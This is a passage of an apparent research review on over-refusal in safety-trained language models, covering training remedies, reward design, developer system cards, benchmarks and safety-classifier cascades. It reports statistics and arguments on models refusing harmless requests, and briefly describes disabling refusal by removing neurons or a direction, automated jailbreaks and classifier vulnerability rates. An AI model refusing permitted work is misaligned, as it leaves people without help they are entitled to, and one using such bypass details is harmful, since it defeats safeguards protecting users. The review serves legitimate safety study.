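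Neither explanation fully accounts for over-refusal that persists when the training data include look-alikes with correct answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) offers two reasons, based mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One concerns the model's representations, the lists of numbers that its successive layers produce from a prompt. Harmful prompts and look-alikes form visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlap in later layers, so the model seems to represent the difference and then partly lose it. However, this evidence comes from plots that compress many dimensions into a few, which can make separate groups appear to overlap.

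The other reason concerns optimisation. Refusals repeat the same phrases, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers differ from one another, and their gradients are more scattered. Chen and colleagues also found that the harmful gradients align better with refusing a look-alike than with answering it. Training on harmful prompts therefore tends to increase

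margin = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

for look-alikes too. Other research also suggests that refusal depends on a small part of the model. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, attackers can largely disable it by removing a few thousand neurons or a single direction in the model's activations.

In all three explanations, refusal spreads to prompts that the model processes similarly to harmful ones, regardless of how a person would interpret them. They differ in which remedy should help most. If triggers are the main problem, a few harmless examples that closely match the harmful ones should work better than a large general set. If the similarity predates safety training, teaching the model to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones before teaching it to refuse should help. If repetitive refusals overwhelm the other examples, changing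 the refusals should reduce over-refusal even with the same prompts.

### Adding harmless counterexamples

Xue and colleagues tested the first prediction by turning their triggers into 248 harmless training examples. They compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| Measure | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
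|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples did far better than Alpaca with about 1% as much data, but the model still refused many more harmless requests than before safety training. It also refused fewer harmful requests than with Alpaca. Using less closely matched examples cut the share of harmful requests it answered to 3–4% but raised refusals of everyday requests to 55–60%. Part of the gain therefore came from answering more harmful requests in exchange for refusing fewer harmless ones.

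The comparison probably makes general data look worse than they are. A model that refuses 99% of database questions is useless, and Lu and colleagues got much milder over-refusal from a similar amount of Alpaca data. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword search, which is error-prone.

Adding harmless prompts to safety training doesn't always reduce over-refusal much. When Lu and colleagues did this with prompts from XSTest, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts instead of 34%, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%. Qwen still refused 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts, even though it had been trained on prompts from that test.

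The downside of counterexamples is clearest in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, with and without 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. They tried three styles of safety reasoning and tested over-refusal on 150 other XSTest prompts. To test safety, they asked the model 50 harmful questions in three ways: unchanged, rewritten to be persuasive, and through an automated attack that repeatedly revises the prompt.

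Without the harmless examples, over-refusal reached 54.7%, and two or three of 150 attempts to get harmful content succeeded (1.3–2.0%). With them, over-refusal was 6.7–12.0%, and six to eleven of the 150 attempts succeeded (4.0–7.3%). Both versions were far safer than the original model, which had refused almost no harmless prompts, but 63% of attacks on it succeeded.

One hundred harmless examples are easy to collect, but whether adding them is worthwhile depends on the policy. In the least favorable case, they prevented about 43 wrong refusals per 100 look-alikes and allowed six more harmful answers per 100 attacks. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, adding the examples is worthwhile only when the model receives at least 14 look-alikes for every attack. That ratio could easily hold for a general chatbot but not for questions about pathogens.

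### Teaching the difference first

Lu and colleagues' remedy is contrastive refinement, a training stage that comes before ordinary safety training and contains no refusals. They take 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble toxic ones, along with 500 toxic prompts, and train the model so that its middle-layer representations are similar within each group but different between the two. They keep the later layers frozen during this stage.

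On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. On Llama 3 8B, the first share rose from 59% to 85% and the second fell from 93% to 91%. The gains on XSTest were also large, but the model had trained on those prompts. However, Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated its general answers better than those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time.

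Chen and colleagues retested contrastive refinement on three chat models, and its advantage mostly disappeared. Fine-tuning with plain counterexamples beat it in eight of 15 comparisons on over-refusal and in all six on safety. This isn't quite a fair replication, because they were promoting a rival method and their models had already had safety training, whereas contrastive refinement is meant to come before that training. But it suggests that the gains depend a lot on the starting model.

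GOAL, a rival method, combines contrastive training with a change to the gradients. It identifies the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful examples, then removes the part of each harmless look-alike's gradient that lies along them. The training set has only 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 look-alikes. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 26% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. Plain fine-tuning on similar data raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%. The model's safety score on JailbreakBench was 96% in all three cases. On another collection of harmful prompts, its score fell from 99.8% to 97.9% with plain fine-tuning and to 98.6% with GOAL.

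Chen and colleagues also tested the two parts of GOAL separately. Changing the gradients worked better than contrastive training in 14 of 15 comparisons on over-refusal. This favours the explanation based on repetitive refusals, though five of the 14 differences were smaller than one percentage point.

### Explaining the harm without refusing

If repetitive refusals are part of the problem, the simplest remedy is to remove them from the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safety response into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety responses.

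Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a house or a balloon after it was trained on both refusals and rationales. When it was trained on rationales alone, it warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous, but explained how to blow up a balloon.

| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
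|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Rationale, then refusal | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |

The harmless prompts here are from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. Moving the refusal to the end of the response raised Llama's compliance with harmless prompts by 21 points, although the content was nearly the same. This fits Lu and colleagues' focus on the start of the response. When every safety response opens with the same words, the model can learn to produce them from a few alarming cues in the prompt. Training on responses that open by discussing the request is more likely to make the model process what the user is asking.

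How specific the rationale is also affects how often the model refuses. Llama answered 80% of the harmless prompts after training on rationales that named the harmful act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), compared with 66% after training on rationales that referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior". But with the specific rationales it also answered more of the harmful prompts, 5% instead of 2%.

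Removing the refusals did not make the models easier to jailbreak. Across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% with rationales alone and 21% with rationales and refusals. Mistral's was 15% and 16%, respectively. The remaining drawback is the small rise in harmful answers to plain requests.

### Training from a written policy

The remedies so far need someone to prepare good responses or counterexamples, which takes time whenever the content policy changes. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train on the policy itself:

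1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. A filter keeps the requests for which seeing the policy most changes the reply of the model in training.
3. The model, called the student, replies to each request without seeing the policy.
4. A copy of the model, called the teacher, sees the policy as well. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

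The student learns to behave as if the policy were in front of it. Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses written by a stronger model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, average of four tests | 31.5% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts fully answered | 94.4% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
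| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 51.70% | 45.95% | 51.25% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 53.4% | 40.4% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign is a Pareto improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on these measures, but not over the original model, because it doubled over-refusal from 5.6% to 11.2%. Choosing requests with the filter, rather than choosing the same number at random, raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 74% to 88% on one test and from 72% to 84% on another, with little change in over-refusal.

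Placing the policy in the system prompt takes less compute but worked less well. With the policy in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B fully answered 85.2% of the harmless prompts, and harmful compliance fell only to 19.3%. The method also depends on having a clear policy, and Wu and colleagues note that real policies can be long, ambiguous or overlapping. They tested only single-turn text requests.

### Ability lost along the way

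The 13-point drop in mathematics under ordinary fine-tuning is serious, and scores also fell in specialist fields. After ordinary fine-tuning on a medical safety policy, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 59% to 46%. With PolicyAlign, it fell only to 57%.

The loss probably comes from copying another model's responses more than from learning to be safe. Two reinforcement-learning methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which train a model on its own scored replies, also kept nearly all of Qwen's knowledge and mathematics. They did not prevent over-refusal, however, and the model fully answered only 82–85% of XSTest's harmless prompts. (Rewards that grade the content of the answer are a separate remedy.)

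Zhang and colleagues found an even larger loss when they trained reasoning models to give one fixed refusal without reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test fell from 92% to 52%, and Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test fell from 64% to 26%. The DeepSeek model stayed at about 92–93% when the safety examples included some reasoning. Training on fixed refusals seems to have taught the models to skip the reasoning they needed for other tasks.

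### Stronger safety data can still backfire

Keeping harmful text out of pretraining might avoid the problem, because the model would have less to unlearn. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harm, pretrained models on different selections of it and gave every model the same kind of safety training. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, they then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

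| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| As above, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| As above, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text kept the information but added context, for example by turning a caption about postcards of lynchings into a parent explaining racism to a child. The five-point rise from filtering comes from one small model after one kind of fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes models more dangerous in general. The much larger drop from adding explanations is more convincing.

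The effect on over-refusal is unclear. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics, but they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

More targeted safety data may also increase over-refusal. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues estimated which training examples most affected refusal in OLMo2-7B and rewrote the responses to encourage it. In the most effective version, the safety score on harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but the score on XSTest fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples changed each score by less than 0.02. Luo and colleagues interpret the XSTest result as over-refusal and suspect that their definition of safety refusal was too broad.

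That interpretation may be incomplete. Rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal also lowered the XSTest score, to 0.252, which over-refusal alone can hardly explain. The version that encouraged refusal raised the score on harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 0.644 to 0.764. The experiment shows that a large gain in safety can come with a large loss on a standard over-refusal test, but it doesn't show that refusals caused the entire loss.

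### From small models to deployed systems

Developers can often use these remedies to reduce over-refusal by much more than harmful compliance rises. The weak correlation across models was not enough to establish this. It is uncertain how much a frontier developer would gain, because the experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of which had little or no safety training to start with. A larger model may already distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person, so contrastive refinement or matched counterexamples would have fewer mistakes to correct.

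The choice of tests adds to the uncertainty. Most of the studies rely on XSTest or OR-Bench, which have been public for years, and several trained their models on prompts from the same sets. Zhang and colleagues held out the XSTest prompts they used for testing, but those prompts were still similar in style to the training examples. A method that teaches a model to answer questions about killing computer processes may not stop it from refusing a biologist who asks about designing an enzyme.

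Retraining the model also can't remove refusals that come from a separate filter, as most of the Claude models' refusals in RefusalBench probably did.

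## Grading the answer instead of the request

Most safety training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that the content policy allows.

Two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, illustrate the problem. Both ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, including which parts to buy, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the one that starts with "Tell me how to". Someone who wanted the details for a bad purpose could therefore get them by wording the request like an engineering exercise.

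### Three ways to respond

The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3 and which trains a model to reason about the written policy before it replies. The first stage is supervised:

1. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has its own written policy. OpenAI adds this policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
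2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
4. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone.

The aim is the same as PolicyAlign's. In the original version of deliberative alignment, the added instruction told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives it three options:

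- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out operational detail, if the policy restricts the content without forbidding it outright
- a refusal with a short reason and a constructive alternative, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer helps indirectly, for example with relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is

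r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves open a particular bicycle lock. The question is dual-use, since it could come from a thief or from a cyclist who is choosing a lock. Here are three invented answers:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for opening the lock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The lock's general weakness, and what to look for in a better one | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

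The limited answer scores far higher than the instructions or the refusal. It could never score highest under training that only rewards the correct choice between answering and refusing, because either the instructions or the refusal would get full marks, depending on how the developer had labelled the request. Multiplying the two scores also works better than adding them. If they were added, the instructions would get 1 and the refusal 1.1, so an unsafe answer would score almost as well as a refusal.

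Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but the formula doesn't quite enforce that. Suppose a fourth answer adds a few practical details, which raises h to 0.9 and lowers s to 0.7. Its reward is 0.63, slightly more than the limited answer gets. The model can therefore gain by violating the policy slightly, and how often this happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores small violations.

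Unlike the threshold rule, the reward does not include the probability that the user is malicious. The developer has to account for malicious users in the policy, by deciding how much detail is acceptable for everyone who might ask.

### A policy about answers

A reward that grades answers needs a policy that describes unsafe answers. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a prompt. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for committing a crime can all do that. General information usually doesn't, so a user who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves can get a broad overview of well-known methods.

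Intent still matters when the user states it. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. But a user who plans to steal a car and doesn't say so gets the same overview as everyone else.

### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The two models in the controlled pair resemble OpenAI's o4-mini and have the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The other pair is o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many other ways, so only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training method.

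The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. Two-thirds of the prompts were about illicit behaviour, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and judged whether each answer followed the policy. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

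These are the changes from refusal training to safe completion:

| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

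GPT-5's safe answers were also more helpful than o3's for all three kinds of intent. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

The large gain in helpfulness is on malicious prompts, where over-refusal isn't the problem. Replacing "I can't help with that" with safety advice raises a reply's score from 1 to 2, and offering useful alternatives raises it to 3, so most of the gain probably comes from better refusals. Better refusals are useful, but a developer can get them without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by making refusals more explanatory and constructive. Helpfulness on benign prompts comes closest to measuring over-refusal, and the controlled pair differed only slightly on it.

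Leaving unsafe answers out of the helpfulness scores also means that average helpfulness can rise even though some legitimate users get less help than before. GPT-5 declined to give any numbers for the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full. It recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank. This reply would be less useful to a licensed fireworks technician than o3's. But o3's answer is unsafe under the policy, so it doesn't count towards o3's helpfulness, while GPT-5's reply counts as safe and fairly helpful.

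The evidence on severity is stronger. Another grader, which did not have the policy, rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. In both pairs, safe-completion training shifted the unsafe answers from moderate and high harm towards low and negligible harm.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on 620 biology prompts. For most, a detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm, but some only looked dangerous. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This share can fall because a model gives more mildly harmful answers, but GPT-5 was also safer overall, so it must have given fewer moderately or highly harmful ones.

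Finally, outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them rated each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. They did not see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
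| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Safe completion reduced the share of answers in the lowest safety category by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. Reviewers were much more likely to choose the safe-completion model's answer as the one that best balanced helpfulness against harm. These ratings are the best evidence for the method because they don't depend on OpenAI's definition of harm. But the reviewers had not asked the questions themselves, and they may be easier to satisfy with a partial answer than someone who needs the missing part.

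### OpenAI's results in 2026

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities and safety. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI also found that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgemental caveats. It tested the model alone, without the product's filters.

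OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by building it from the kinds of conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing prompts this way probably favours the newest model, which can look better than older models just by making different mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to score lower because the attacks had been designed to beat them.

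The name of OpenAI's main safety measure, "safe completion rate", is also confusing. It is the share of replies and actions that don't break the policy, so a bare refusal counts as a safe completion. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI put the same kind of test under the heading "Disallowed Content", which describes it better. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the claim of a Pareto improvement depends on the separate measure of helpfulness on legitimate requests.

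### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives both of Claude Opus 5's error rates on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested its models in two settings, again without outside filters. One was the developer API with no system prompt. The other was claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful compliance, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
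|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |

All of these rates are low. On the API, Opus 5's over-refusal rate is 0.26 percentage points lower than Opus 4.8's, but its harmful compliance rate is 1.12 points higher. If a model received 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, switching to Opus 5 would prevent about 23 wrong refusals for each additional harmful answer. With that mix, a developer who considers a harmful answer 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal should prefer Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Fable 5 does better than Opus 5 on both measures in this setting.

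Every model in the table complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones on claude.ai than through the API. The system prompt seems mostly to move the threshold for refusing, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment. The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the API figures combine runs with and without reasoning, while Opus 5 always reasons on claude.ai.

Anthropic attributes most of Opus 5's lower safety on the API to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than they should have. Some answers about disordered eating gave users personal numeric targets. In another case, the model refused to help coordinate fake social media posts, but explained the refusal so thoroughly that the user could have learned how platforms detect them. Any training that favours fuller replies carries this risk, because they can include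 harmful details that a bare refusal, though unhelpful, would leave out.

The rates in the table also come from single prompts. On requests about suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of Opus 5's replies to single risky prompts on the API were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of longer conversations, with a margin of error of nine points. On claude.ai, it did so in 90% of longer conversations. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had already reported very low over-refusal and some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm.

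A very low over-refusal rate in a developer's own test may not match what specialists experience. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of Anthropic's harmless prompts, compared with 57% of those in RefusalBench. Anthropic's prompts cover many more topics, and its test leaves out the filters that run outside the model. The RefusalBench figure is the relevant one for a biologist who uses the deployed product.

### When the policy changes too

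OpenAI and Anthropic write the policies, train their models to follow them and grade the results. If a company changes the policy at the same time as the model, it can record an improvement that comes entirely from the new definitions.

Suppose 100 people ask about common methods of car theft. An old model refuses all of them, and a new model gives each of them a general overview:

| Policy used for grading | Old model | New model |
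|---|---|---|
| Old policy: no advice about theft | No errors | 100 harmful answers |
| New policy: general overviews allowed | 100 over-refusals | No errors |

Each model makes no errors under its own policy. A developer who grades both under the new policy will report that over-refusal fell from 100% to zero with no increase in harm, although the new model gives out information the old one withheld. The new policy may well be more sensible, since the overview would hardly help a thief. But the improvement comes from changing what counts as harm, and the new model may be no better at recognising dangerous requests.

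Yuan and colleagues don't say which policy the refusal-trained model in their controlled pair learned, so some of its disadvantage on the automatic grades could come from the policy change. Grading both models under both policies would separate that effect from the effect of the training method. The policy change is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the outside reviewers, who graded without a policy, also preferred safe completion. Comparisons across system cards are much weaker evidence, and OpenAI cautions against them because its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

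### An outside test on health questions

Independent researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing their own test. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on questions about health. The researchers built the test much as Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench. The open model Kimi K2 rewrote 2,306 harmful prompts, and the researchers kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven moderation models judged harmless. A hard subset contains the about 1,000 rewrites that ten or more of the tested models refused.

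| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% |
| o4-mini | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% |

GPT-5 refused more often than o4-mini, which predates safe completion, and it did so in all seven of the benchmark's health categories. This looks bad for safe completion, but Zhang and colleagues identified refusals by searching for keywords. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question starts with "Sorry—I can't help with detailed" instructions and then offers several kinds of help. A keyword search would probably count it as a refusal.

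The benchmark also measures the content of replies. Another model, Grok 4, sorted the replies by how much they helped, and Zhang and colleagues counted every partial or full answer as a safe completion. GPT-5 scored high on this measure as well as on refusals, so many of its replies probably counted as both refusals and safe completions. Some of the refusals were real, though. On prompts that Grok 4 classified as dual-use, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to refuse, while Qwen-Max and Gemini 3 Pro tended to answer.

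Qwen-Max scored best, with almost no refusals and a safe completion rate of about 70%. But the formula for that rate counts a full answer as a success even if it contains something dangerous, so a model that complies with everything would score very well. Qwen-Max also refused fewer of the original harmful prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models did.

The hard prompts may also not all be harmless. One asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making images of a skin growth support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models, including GPT-5, refused, and they were arguably right to do so under a policy against medical misinformation. Human reviewers checked the categories of the original harmful prompts but not whether the rewrites were harmless, and Grok 4 labelled some of the hard prompts as malicious. GPT-5 refused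 only 6.5 percentage points more of these prompts than o4-mini, a difference that apologetic openings and doubtful labels could easily explain.

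## Separate filters, fallback models and access by user

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put safety classifiers around it. This makes the content policy quicker to change. It also lets the developer send doubtful requests to a weaker model and apply different rules to different users, which are hard to do through training alone. But the classifiers require more computation and also make mistakes.

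### From a list of rules to a classifier

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a constitution covering chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, but allows lists of common medications and explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

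The list becomes a classifier in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused by accident.
3. Automated rewriting adds translations, paraphrases and jailbreak attempts, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms.
4. The developer adds ordinary harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms.
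5. A language model trains on all of this to estimate the probability that a text is harmful.

Sharma and colleagues found that the allowed half of the list was essential for limiting over-refusal. It serves much the same purpose as matched counterexamples in safety training. When the policy changes, the developer edits the list and repeats the steps without retraining the main model.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete text was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users therefore didn't have to wait for a check of the finished answer, but a false alarm could cut off a harmless answer partway through.

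With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

### A cheap check before a stronger one

A classifier that is itself a language model has to process everything it screens, and nearly all of that is homework, emails and computer code. A cascade saves most of this effort. A cheap classifier screens all the traffic and sends only what it flags to a stronger one. The average cost per exchange is

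average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the strong check, and e is the share of traffic that gets the strong one.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) initially built a cascade whose first check used a third as much compute as the stronger second check and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If c₂, the compute for the second check, is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first check accounts for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from it.

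They replaced the first check with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while answering. For one of Google's open models, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction they report.

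The lightweight check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone. But the strong classifier can't correct its misses. As *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, points out, the strong classifier examines only what the lightweight one flags. A developer therefore sets the first threshold low and leaves the fine distinctions to the strong classifier.

Google's version for Gemini, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), has two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a more expensive language model decides those in between. According to *Exstill*, the probe passes on about 8% of traffic, and the combination beats the expensive model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Those figures don't quite fit together, since running the expensive model on 8% of traffic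 should cost at least 8% as much as running it on everything, so they may describe different settings.

### How much the newer classifiers improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the last column, a "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
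|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One check of both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last design adds about 1% extra computing and has a 0.05% refusal rate, compared with 23.7% and 0.38% for the 2025 system. The 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same filter would probably add proportionally more to a model that needs less computing.

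The computing saving is large on any comparison, but the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports is not a like-for-like comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the newest design cut refusals by about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%. Adding the probe in the final step therefore raised refusals slightly but reduced computing by a factor of eight.

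It may also have improved security, but the evidence is weak. The testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the newest design, and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the oldest. With only one success, the true rate for the newest design could easily be several times higher than the measured one.

Extra checks use computing power and can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the checks around GPT-6 Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may have to review an action before a paused task continues, while on the API the task stops.

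### Fable 5 launches behind a wide filter

For years, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, came with much broader classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's outputs to train a competitor). When they flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. API customers got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves. Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed, was available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers.

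Nearly every biology request went to Opus. Anthropic said this was because it was worried about well-funded malicious groups and because the new model was better at real scientific work. For example, the model could predict how genetic changes affect shell assembly in a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic knew that the filter was too broad. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

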